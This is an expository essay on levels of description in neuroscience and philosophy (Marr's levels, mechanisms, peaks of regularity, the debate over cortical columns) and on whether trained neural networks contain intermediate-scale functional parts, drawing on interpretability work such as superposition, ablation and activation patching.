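# Levels of description in neuroscience and the search for intermediate-scale parts in trained neural networks

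## The scales at which a brain or a network can be described

Anatomists describe the body at several scales, from single cells to organs such as the heart and lungs. A surgeon who repairs a heart valve does not need to track each of its cells. Neuroscientists also describe the brain at several scales, from the junctions between nerve cells to networks that span the cortex, but they disagree about which of the scales in between contain real functional units. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Training leaves such a program with millions or billions of numbers. Researchers can read every number, but they do not know whether the numbers form stable parts with their own functions. Voss and colleagues (2021) wondered in *Branch Specialization* whether a network has a "heart" or a "brain region".

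In *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation*, Dean (2017) separated microscale accounts of single brain cells from macroscale accounts of behaviour, and called whatever connects the two mesoscale. Dean compared this with computing, where a programmer thinks about a stack or a cache and ignores the transistors underneath. The comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody designed the middle scales of a brain or a trained network. Engineers designed the stack and the cache, so those parts certainly exist. In an artificial network, the mesoscale covers everything between single neurons or features and the whole model. An intermediate-scale unit is a group of neurons or features at this scale that somebody proposes as a functional part. Someone can describe a system at some scale (a "level", in one of that word's several senses) without claiming that such units exist.

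### Two ladders

From small to large, the usual rungs are these:

| Brain | How the rung is known | Artificial network | How the rung is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Microscopes show it | Weight | The architecture fixes it |
| Nerve cell | Microscopes show it | Neuron | The architecture fixes it |
| Local circuit or column | Researchers infer it from wiring and recordings | Feature | Researchers must find it after training |
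| Area | Researchers infer it from anatomy, recordings and the effects of damage | Circuit | Researchers must find it after training |
| Large-scale network | Researchers infer it from brain imaging and the effects of damage | Layer | The architecture fixes it |
| Whole brain | Plain to see | Whole model | The architecture fixes it |

A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. A column is a narrow patch running through the depth of the cortex, whose cells supposedly work together. An area is a larger region, such as the primary visual cortex. A large-scale network is a set of areas, often far apart, that become active for the same kind of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) lists four such networks that neuroscientists have described in humans: one for language, one for reasoning about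 other minds, one for intuitive physics, and a "multiple demand" network for formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic.

Only the first two rows pair things that resemble each other, and the resemblance is loose. A layer comes at about the same place in the order as a large-scale brain network, but it is not its counterpart. The levels in the right-hand column also do not nest. A feature can be spread across all the neurons of a layer, and a circuit can run through several layers while using very little of each.

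Neurons, attention heads and layers are easy to locate because the architecture fixes them, but they are not necessarily functional parts, which researchers still have to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that explains networks by their internal workings, concluded that none of the three is a natural unit for dividing up a network. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, some representations seem to extend over more than one layer, and experiments that edit whole layers suggest that a layer is too coarse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about neurons, heads and individual weights.

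### What a network consists of

A layer is one stage of a network's computation: it takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next stage. A weight is a number that training sets and that then stays the same for every input; it determines how strongly one quantity influences another. An activation is a number that the network computes afresh for each input. A neuron, in the simplest case, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function *f*:

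a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an offset that training also sets, and a is the neuron's activation. A common choice of *f*, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Large language models use a design called the transformer, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it for readers without a technical background. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. A layer has two components. The first, attention, consists of attention heads that work in parallel. At each position in the text, a head computes how much information to draw from each earlier position and brings it over. The second,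 the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles every position separately, and the units inside it are the MLP neurons. In Llama models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, a small elaboration of the formula above. Both components add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons, but nobody assigns a task to any of them. Any division of labour in the finished model is a by-product of this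 procedure, and a second run from a different random start (a different seed) need not produce the same one.

### Features and superposition

Some neurons in trained networks nearly stand for one thing. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found families of neurons that respond to curves, each member to a different orientation. But they also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

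Olah and colleagues therefore took the feature as their basic unit. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that represents some property of the input. Each direction is a weighted combination of neurons, sometimes containing only one. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them to carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, one circuit activates a car neuron when it detects windows in the upper part of an image patch and wheels in the lower part. The next layer, though, spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

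In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

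Trigonometry shows why this can work. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring arrow gives cos 72°, about 0.31, where the correct value is 0. A reading along either of the two far arrows gives cos 144°, about −0.81. A ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, and a negative offset can remove the small positive ones. When several features are present at once, their readings mix and the errors are harder to filter out, so the arrangement is useful only when features are rare.

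A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime in which the number of features present at any moment is far smaller than the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the total number of features, which is in turn far smaller than the number of patterns those features can form. With 1,000 features and at most three present at a time, there are about 167 million possible patterns. The paper also cites recent findings that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, so even the definition used by Olah and colleagues may be too narrow.

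Superposition complicates any search for larger parts. If the features that serve one ability are spread across neurons that also serve another, grouping neurons cannot separate the two abilities, although grouping directions might. An analyst has to choose what to group first, and neurons and directions are not the only candidates. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the units that affect behaviour are, in many cases, products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role it fills. Other researchers study the geometry of activity across many neurons without first identifying smaller parts, an approach that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) places one level above circuits.

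### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers study what part of a network does by ablating it, which means removing or overwriting some of its activations and seeing what fails. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated units in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each a neuron applied at every position in the image. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. On a ski-resort-or-not test, where guessing scores 50%, setting those four to zero cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

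The experiment clearly shows that ski-resort recognition depends on a few units. It does not establish that the 20 units form a ski-resort module, because the experimenters chose them with ski resorts in mind and they may have nothing else in common. A detector for snow or trees is useful for many other scenes, and Bau and colleagues found that the units easiest to interpret were the ones that mattered to many classes.

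Removing part of a network can also cause severe damage without revealing what that part does. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few individual weights in OLMo-1B, a small language model, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose 3,663-fold. Four other models collapsed similarly. In five more, they chose the weights by magnitude alone and zeroing them had no measurable effect, though this may only mean that magnitude is a poor guide to which weights are critical. The weights whose loss made models collapse are important, but nothing suggests that they have a task.

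Activation patching is a more selective form of interference. In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second but overwrites the activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones. Those activations were enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks if the answer changes to "Paris", but not if it stays "Rome".

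The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that activations for the Colosseum prompt also encode that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. Ablation disrupts all of this information, while patching from another English sentence about a landmark preserves what the two sentences share. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language.

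Both methods can miss a part that has a substitute. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the original head looked less important than it was. Results also vary with the measure of success and with the value that replaces the original activation (zero, an average, or one from another input). According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave these choices implicit.

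### How large the middle is

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each containing 64 attention heads and 28,672 MLP neurons. The Llama 3.1 model of that size has the same dimensions. Each model has 5,120 heads and 2,293,760 MLP neurons in total, with roughly 30,000 weights per neuron. By comparison, Dean put the brain of a fruit fly at 100,000 nerve cells and about 10 million synapses.

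Han and colleagues looked for the neurons behind particular abilities by taking the top-ranked 0.1% for each task. In this model that is about 2,300 neurons, or 29 per layer on average. Across their six models, the sets ranged from 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. Groups of this size are mesoscale because they are too big to understand one neuron at a time but still a tiny fraction of the model. However, every ranking has a top 0.1%, so this selection alone doesn't show that the neurons form a part of anything.

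In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) expects features to outnumber a large model's millions of neurons, so his hope of understanding such models depends on there being some further organisation above the features. Predicting, monitoring or altering a model part by part also depends on that organisation. If it exists, changing one part should leave most of the others unaffected. Otherwise, an edit that looks local may damage abilities that nobody thought to test.

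Whether trained networks contain stable intermediate-scale units is therefore a separate question from how to tell if they do. A stable unit is a group that keeps its members and its function from one input to the next and reappears when training starts from another seed. Current methods might miss such units, and a method might return neat groups from a network that has none.

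## What neuroscientists and philosophers mean by a level

Neuroscientists speak of levels of size, theory, processing, control and much else, and a claim that holds for one of these uses may fail for another. In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes the uses by asking what kinds of items are ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level. In an American high school, for example, the items are students, seniors are higher than juniors because they are in a later year, and two juniors are on the same level because both are in their third year.

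Four uses bear on whether a brain or a network has intermediate-scale units:

| Sense | Items in the ranking | What makes one higher | What puts two on the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marr's levels | Descriptions of one system | It leaves out more of the physical detail | They answer the same kind of question |
| Levels of size | Objects | It is larger | They are about equally large |
| Levels of mechanisms | Wholes and their working parts | The other is one of its working parts | Craver gives no full answer |
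| Peaks of regularity | Families of objects | Its members are wholes made of the other's members | They belong to the same peak |

### Computation, algorithm and implementation

David Marr set out three levels in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. An earlier memo by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four "nearly independent" levels, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware.

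Colour vision is a standard example. The problem is to estimate the colour of a surface while the light on it varies, so that a lemon looks yellow both at noon and under a lamp. One possible algorithm compares the light from the lemon with the light from its surroundings. Cone cells in the eye and the nerve cells behind them would implement it. The car circuit in InceptionV1 is an example from a neural network. The problem is to recognise a car, the algorithm checks for windows above wheels, and the weights between neurons implement the check.

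The same algorithm can serve different computations. Craver points out that a system that subtracts can also divide if its inputs are logarithms, because log a − log b = log(a/b). Whether it is subtracting or dividing depends on what its inputs represent, which depends on the system's surroundings as well as its machinery.

Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, describe Marr's three levels as three ways of describing the same whole. The algorithm is not a part of the computation the way a piston is part of an engine, and its place in the middle of Marr's list does not make it intermediate in size. Wimsatt, in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), also holds that Marr's levels are not levels of parts and wholes, and says philosophers of psychology commonly confuse the two.

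A network of two neurons can follow an algorithm even though it has no scale between the single neuron and the whole network. In a large network, every step of an algorithm might involve every neuron. So a researcher who discovers the procedure a language model uses to add numbers has not yet found a mesoscale part. Finding one also requires evidence that separate groups of neurons or features carry out the separate steps.

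### Levels of size

Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski drew the best-known diagram of levels in the nervous system in 1992. It runs from molecules, at about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), through synapses, nerve cells, networks, maps and systems to the whole central nervous system, at about a metre. In this scheme, things of similar size are on the same level wherever they occur, so puffins and porcupines, to use Craver's example, are on roughly the same level.

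We can't tell from an object's place on this scale what it does or whether it is a unit of anything. A random set of neurons as large as the sets Han and colleagues selected is just as mesoscale in this sense.

Size is also harder to define in a network than in a brain. A feature spread across a whole layer is small if measured in dimensions but large if measured in neurons, so any claim about the size of a network's parts has to specify the unit.

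### Levels of mechanisms

Craver focuses mainly on mechanisms, which he defines as sets of interacting parts whose organisation produces some activity of the whole. One item is at a lower level than another if it is a working part of the other, meaning that it lies inside the whole and contributes to what the whole does.

His main example is a rat learning its way through a maze. The top level is the whole spatial memory system at work. One level down, the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, forms a map of the maze. Below that, synapses between cells in the hippocampus grow stronger, a process called long-term potentiation. Lower still, molecules called NMDA receptors help start this process.

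A working part must contribute to what the whole does, as well as lie inside it. Craver gives the example of Eric, who plays for a championship pool team. The muscles that move his cue contribute to the team's victory, but his hair does not. Someone could also divide a dog into a front quarter, two midsections and a hindquarter, which are parts in the ordinary sense but not working parts. An analyst could divide a network just as arbitrarily, for example into blocks of 1,000 neurons in the order the computer stores them.

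The arrangement of the parts also has to matter. Craver observes that if someone rebuilt the cells of a hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama, the result would have the same mass but could no longer process information. Mass is an aggregate, a sum over the parts. The average size of a trained network's weights is an aggregate in this sense, because shuffling the weights at random leaves it unchanged while destroying everything the network can do.

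Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this way of thinking to trained networks. They expect that the working parts will often be circuits or subspaces. One of their cases is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. This error was easy to explain and predict because the researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words. The neurons count as working parts because their activity helps explain what the whole model does.

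Levels of this kind exist only within one mechanism. It makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is higher or lower than a filtering unit in the kidney, because neither contributes to what the other does. The same would be true in a language model. A group of neurons could be an intermediate part of the mechanism for translation but not belong to the mechanism for arithmetic, and the two mechanisms could have different numbers of levels.

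Some mechanisms have no intermediate level. Povich and Craver give the example of a regular network of simple nodes, which has no cleanly separable parts larger than a node and smaller than the whole. They do expect living things to have such parts, for a reason the economist Herbert Simon illustrated with a story about two watchmakers. Tempus must hold all the pieces of a watch in place until it is finished, and loses everything at each interruption. Hora builds stable subassemblies first, loses only the one in hand when interrupted, and prospers. Critics objected that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece. Povich and Craver reply that the argument is about stability, and that a system with nearly independent parts can lose or repair one without upsetting the others.

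It is unclear how far this argument applies to artificial networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and an engineer who interrupts a run can resume from the saved weights, so separable parts don't offer the advantage they gave Hora. Other pressures might still favour such parts, but Simon's story alone is no reason to assume that a trained network has them.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver's test for a working part is called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. In *Levels of Organization*, Eronen (2015) illustrates the test with the rod cells of the eye, which help turn light into electrical signals. An experimenter can alter the signals by changing a rod cell's voltage, and can alter the rod cell's activity by shining light on the retina.

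Ablating units, as Bau and colleagues did in their ski-resort experiment, is the upward half of this test for a network. The downward half would be to show the network ski resorts and check that the same units respond when intact. Activity alone would not be enough, because a unit that responds may contribute nothing to the answer.

Povich and Craver regard passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for being part of a mechanism. The cylinder walls of a car engine are part of the mechanism although they do not change while the engine runs, and changing a redundant part may not affect the whole. In trained networks, the fixed weights correspond to the cylinder walls, and the backup attention heads correspond to redundant parts.

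The main philosophical objection concerns the word "changing". Craver took his notion of a manipulation from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one thing affects a second thing only through the first. But a whole contains its parts. The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes the argument that nobody can manipulate a part and its whole independently, as an ideal intervention requires. The relation between them does not look causal either. Craver cites an example from the philosopher David Lewis, that saying a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to say its first half. Krickel, who defends Craver's account in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, describes the charge as one of inconsistency, because the account uses a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed not to be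 causal.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), answered the critics with an amended account they call matched interlevel experiments. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), deny that this account escapes the confusion.

Experiments on networks mostly avoid this objection. An experimenter changes what a whole network is doing by giving it a different input, and the input is not part of the network. The experiment then follows an ordinary causal path from the input through some group of neurons to the output. The remaining dispute is whether lying on that path makes the group a working part.

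Mutual manipulability has another weakness, which matters more for the mesoscale. It can show that a group of neurons contributes to an ability, but not that the group is the right size to count as one part. Eronen notes that a sodium channel inside a rod cell passes the test as well as the cell does, because blocking the channel changes the eye's response and light changes the channel's behaviour. In a network, a single neuron, the group that contains it and the entire layer might all pass.

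### Peaks of regularity

The closest Wimsatt comes to defining a level of organisation is to call it a local maximum of regularity and predictability. If we plotted how regularly things behave against their size, the levels would be the peaks, where things behave much more regularly than things slightly smaller or larger. Wimsatt expects the things at a peak to interact mostly with one another, so a theory about them can ignore most of what happens at other sizes.

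Nerve cells are a plausible peak in regularity, because a modeller can treat each one as a unit with incoming connections, outgoing connections and a threshold, and leave out its molecules. The corresponding finding for a trained network would be, for example, that groups of about 2,000 neurons follow simpler and more reliable rules than groups of 200 or 20,000.

Craver reproduces a 1976 diagram by Wimsatt that shows three imaginable worlds. One has sharp peaks at regular intervals along the whole scale. Another has no sharp peaks, and scientists living there might wonder whether they had chosen the wrong variables. The third, Wimsatt's conjecture about our own world, has a high, narrow peak at single atoms, then peaks that become lower and broader as size increases, until they merge.

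Wimsatt argues that convention does not determine where the peaks fall. He considers a rule that starts a new level at every doubling, as when one cell becomes two and then four. After an embryo's first few divisions, the rule no longer identifies anything of interest, because some cells die, others keep dividing, and the body's working units do not come in powers of two. Size is a good guide to level because many forces become important or negligible at particular sizes. A dust particle and a bacterium, for example, jiggle in water in much the same way. But size is not decisive, since a black hole as small as a bacterium would not jiggle at all.

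Wimsatt thinks some systems have no clear levels because causes cross between sizes too freely. He calls such a system a "causal thicket". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) quotes his opinion that the neurophysiological, psychological and social realms are mostly thickets. So he would not predict a clean peak between the nerve cell and the brain. He rules out a world with no levels at all, but he relies on Simon's argument about stable subassemblies, which may not apply to a trained network.

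Craver replies that nobody has tested the hypothesis, and that it is hard to say how anyone would. Things in the valleys of the curve can still be predicted, though this is harder for people without computers, and Craver sees no reason why the limits of human cognition should determine what exists. Counterexamples are also easy to find, such as a five-millimetre louse clinging to a thirteen-metre whale, or a planet holding molecules in its atmosphere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is unclear which regularities to include and how to count them.

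The complaint about measurement is more serious, because Wimsatt claims only that interactions across sizes are less common, and a few exceptions such as lice and whales do not refute that. He also says levels should be robust, meaning that several independent methods should detect them, so his account depends less on any single measure. For a trained network, researchers can record every activation, and a formal measure of predictability could replace human judgement. They would still have to decide which groups of each size to compare, since a layer of a large model contains far too many possible groups of 2,000 neurons to test them all.

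### The case against levels, and a reply

In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Few philosophers now defend this "layer cake". Eronen goes further and argues that philosophers need no separate notion of a level, because nature has part-whole relations and scales, and both are clearer when kept separate. He points out that a thing's position in a part-whole hierarchy often doesn't match its scale. The mechanism by which a rod cell responds to light has parts as different in size as sodium ions and the cell's whole outer segment. Oxygen molecules are parts of wholes as different in size as respiring cells, steel furnaces and the atmosphere.

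He also shows that Craver's account has trouble saying when two things are on the same level. Suppose that two working parts of a mechanism share a level whenever neither is part of the other. A rod cell and a cone cell then share a level, and so do the cone cell and a sodium channel in the rod. It follows that the rod shares a level with its own sodium channel, which the definition forbids. The contradiction disappears if only direct parts of the same mechanism can share a level, but then identical sodium channels in rods and cones are never on the same level. Craver now accepts that his account has no useful notion of two things being on the same level. Eronen concludes that only a hierarchy of parts remains. He adds that neuroscientists talk about levels less often than philosophers suppose. Between 2004 and 2014, the phrase "cellular level" appeared in 572 of roughly 16,500 articles in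 *The Journal of Neuroscience*.

In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik compares six relations that people use to define levels: parts and wholes, size, speed, mechanism, realisation and abstraction. These relations produce different orderings. In an old water system, for example, solder creeps slowly at a single joint until the whole system suddenly fails, so the smaller process is the slower one. She concludes that most of the relations yield nests, in which one thing sits inside another, rather than layers that line up across different things. She accepts at most "quasi-levels", ranges of size in which one kind of cause dominates. For example, chance controls how a species spreads over a few metres, interactions with other species matter most at about a kilometre, habitat at tens to hundreds of kilometres, and climate across a continent.

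Pluralists such as Craver reply that a word can have several legitimate meanings. Craver asks only that people keep them distinct. In 2018, Daniel Brooks and Eronen defended the loose use of "level" as a heuristic for dividing up a problem and deciding where to look next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Potochnik attack the layer cake, which has few supporters left. Potochnik answers that in Brooks and Eronen's examples, the benefit comes from thinking about parts and wholes or from trying new methods, and that readers tend to take a loose metaphor literally.

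The history supports her last point, since she and Craver both document repeated slides from one meaning of "level" to another. But she and Eronen argue against a general ladder for the whole of nature, or for every mechanism in a brain, and neither argument excludes a middle scale in one particular system. Eronen says that peaks of regularity at some scales are compatible with his view. Some philosophers of mechanism have moved in a similar direction. Peter Fazekas, for example, holds that so-called levels of mechanisms are only modules, sets of interacting units within one causal network, which turns the question about levels into a question about whether the modules exist.

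### What "this network has a mesoscale" asserts

If "level" refers to size, the statement is true of every network with more than a handful of neurons, because every such network contains groups larger than one neuron and smaller than the whole. Establishing this requires no experiment, and it does not imply that any of those groups is a unit.

In Marr's sense of "level", the statement could only mean that the network's procedure can be described at a level between a statement of its task and a list of its weights. Whether a network follows a given procedure is an empirical question, but the answer would not be about the sizes of its parts, so "mesoscale" is the wrong word for it.

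If "level" refers to levels of mechanisms, the statement means that, for some named ability, groups larger than a single neuron or feature but smaller than the whole network are working parts, and that each group does its work through the organisation of smaller parts. This empirical claim can turn out false, as it would for Povich and Craver's regular network of simple nodes. It also has to be established separately for each ability.

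Under Wimsatt's definition, the claim is that groups in some middle range of sizes behave more regularly than smaller or larger groups. This is empirical too, once somebody has fixed a measure of regularity and a way to choose the groups. It concerns the network in general rather than one ability. Either empirical claim can be true without the other. The pressure of a gas is highly predictable, although the gas has no working parts between the molecule and the whole. Conversely, a network might contain real working parts of so many different sizes that no size stands out.

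## Cortical columns and brain areas as disputed units

Neuroscientists have debated the cortical column, an intermediate-scale unit, for about seventy years. The idea began with a pattern in recordings from cats. The column was later proposed as the building block of the whole cortex, and some researchers now want to abandon the concept. The concept of a brain area is older and better established, but some of the arguments against columns apply to it too.

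### What Mountcastle recorded

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single nerve cells in the somatic cortex of cats, which handles touch and body position. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) reconstructs the experiments. Mountcastle lowered a fine electrode into the cortex of an anaesthetised cat and looked for the stimulus that made each cell along its path fire. Some cells responded when he bent the cat's hairs, some when he pressed its skin, and others when he rotated a joint or stimulated deeper tissue. When the electrode went straight down through the layers, nearly all the cells it met responded to the same kind of stimulus at almost the same place on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually. In 1957 Mountcastle concluded that the cells form vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide, and called the column an "elementary unit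 of organization".

Anatomists at the time thought of the cortex as a stack of horizontal layers, and Mountcastle's idea of columns met so much scepticism that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper. He had little anatomical evidence because he could not find the electrode's track in most of the brain sections. Roger Sperry's work gave some indirect support. He had made vertical cuts in the cortex of cats and found that the cats could still tell visual patterns apart, which suggested that the cortex could do without some of its horizontal connections. Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell then found similar responses in macaque monkeys. The kind of stimulus that neurons responded to changed about every 500 micrometres, but Mountcastle and Powell saw no border in the tissue at those places.

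### From columns to a theory of the cortex

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the idea to vision. In 1958 they were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex that had not responded to any of their light and dark spots. As they inserted a glass slide, its edge cast a thin moving shadow and the cell fired rapidly. The cell responded to edges at one angle. They later found that cells along a vertical path tend to prefer the same orientation. They suggested that grouping these cells in a column would save wiring, because in their scheme cells with simple responses feed cells with more complex responses to the same orientation.

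Hubel and Wiesel also found ocular dominance columns, in which most cells respond more strongly to one eye than to the other. In macaques, the inputs from the two eyes end in alternating stripes about 0.4 millimetres wide. In 1974 they combined these columns with orientation columns in the hypercolumn, a block of cortex with a full set of orientations and one column for each eye. They proposed that it contained all the machinery needed to analyse one small region of the visual field. Their "ice cube" drawing of the hypercolumn became standard in textbooks.

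Mountcastle generalised further in 1978, proposing that the entire cortex consists of columns that all perform the same computation, and that areas differ only in the inputs their columns receive. One count had found about 110 cells in a narrow cylinder of cortex, wherever the anatomists took it. Developmental studies also showed new cells migrating outward along radial fibres, which would leave them in vertical bands. The theory was attractive because understanding one column would mean understanding much of the cortex.

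Hubel and Wiesel's own results fitted the concept of a column only loosely. Their columns were curved slabs instead of pillars. In one monkey recording, the preferred orientation changed by about 10 degrees every 25 to 30 micrometres, and they could not tell whether it changed in steps or continuously. They admitted that they might have to broaden the definition or else accept that the orientation system was not strictly columnar. An earlier experiment had raised a different doubt. They cut an eye muscle in newborn kittens so that the eyes pointed in different directions, and almost every cell they later recorded responded mainly to one eye. The cells were grouped by eye much more clearly than in normal cats, yet the kittens' vision seemed hardly affected.

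### The case against the column

No one has yet found the column border whose absence troubled Mountcastle. Stained sections show vertical bands of cells, but these are 25 to 50 micrometres wide, far narrower than the columns he had recorded. He later called them minicolumns and proposed that cells within one connect more strongly to each other than to their neighbours, which would make each minicolumn a structural module. Evidence from better tracing methods went against this proposal. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) reports that about 90% of these cells' synapses are with neurons more than 100 micrometres away, well outside the minicolumn.

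Many parts of the cortex also lack columnar responses. The primary auditory cortex contains maps of several sound features, but these maps often cover only some of its layers. In MT, a visual area that responds to motion, cells that signal depth lie in patches that do not line up with the map of preferred direction.

Barrels in the rodent cortex are clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker. They are visible under a microscope and look as much like separate units as anything in the cortex. But when Sato, Gray and colleagues (2007) imaged individual cells in the upper layers for *The Functional Microarchitecture of the Mouse Barrel Cortex*, they found that the average whisker preference changed smoothly within and between barrels, while the preferences of neighbouring cells differed greatly. This shows that a border visible in one layer need not divide the responses in another.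 It doesn't rule out sharper divisions in the deeper layer where barrels are clearest.

Comparisons between animals bear more directly on whether columns have a function. Rats and squirrels have cells that are highly selective for orientation, but no orientation columns. Cats have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but do not whisk. Some primates lack the ocular dominance columns found in others with similar eyesight. Among squirrel monkeys, 30% of those examined had no ocular dominance structures, and others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, although their vision was intact. This comparison is the hardest to explain away because the animals belong to one species. The columns may still provide some small benefit that nobody has measured, but squirrel monkeys can evidently see without them.

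Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence in 2005, fifty years after Mountcastle's first report, and described "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes an earlier suggestion by Dale Purves and colleagues that columns are "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation". On this view, growing connections produce stripes and clusters whether or not these help the animal.

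Defenders reply that columns appear whichever method researchers use. According to *Columnar connectome*, the tens of thousands of neurons in a column differ but share a preference, so one stimulus activates them together. Researchers have seen these joint responses with electrodes, metabolic labels, optical imaging and high-resolution MRI. *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns* adds that tracers injected to follow connections reveal patterns that could be the anatomical counterpart of columns in many regions, including the prefrontal cortex. *The neocortical column*, published in Frontiers in Neuroanatomy in 2012, still described columnar organisation as the most widely held hypothesis about how the cortex processes information.

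Agreement between methods is good evidence that columnar responses exist, and it meets Wimsatt's demand for robustness. But Horton and Adams questioned what columns do, and detecting them with another method does not answer that question. The tracer patterns are relevant to the missing borders but do not explain the squirrel monkey findings.

Columns in the fruit fly's visual system make a stronger case for the column as a unit. The fly's eye has about 750 facets, and *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* (Millard and Pecot, 2018) describes a matching number of columns at each of several later stages of visual processing. Each column contains the same cell types and processes light from one point in space. Some cells combine signals from several columns, but many branch only within their own, partly because neighbouring cells of the same type repel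 each other. Certain mutations make the axons of one kind of colour receptor stray into the next column and impair the flies' choice between ultraviolet and visible light. The mutated genes may have other effects, so the experiment does not isolate the column's contribution to that choice. Still, the fly's columns have known cell types, limits on their connections and a definite function. Barrels and ocular dominance stripes are also visible and repeated, but those properties are not enough to make a structure a functional unit.

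### When to retire a concept

Haueis and Margulies treat concepts as tools and judge them by how well they serve a field's goals. For the column, they say the central goal is to find a building block of the mammalian cortex, meaning an anatomically separate module that performs the same computation everywhere. They argue that a field should retire a concept when it persistently fails to contribute to its central goal. Every useful concept has unsolved problems at some stage, so they count a failure as persistent only when the problems survive better methods and new interpretations.

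By this standard, the column should be dropped as a unit of cortex. Mountcastle knew from the start that borders between columns were missing, and his attempt to solve the problem with minicolumns failed. Better staining did not reveal columns in the regions that seemed to lack them. Differences between species make it very unlikely that columns are a universal component. These problems all count against the same goal, so they are not unrelated gaps that future work might fill one at a time.

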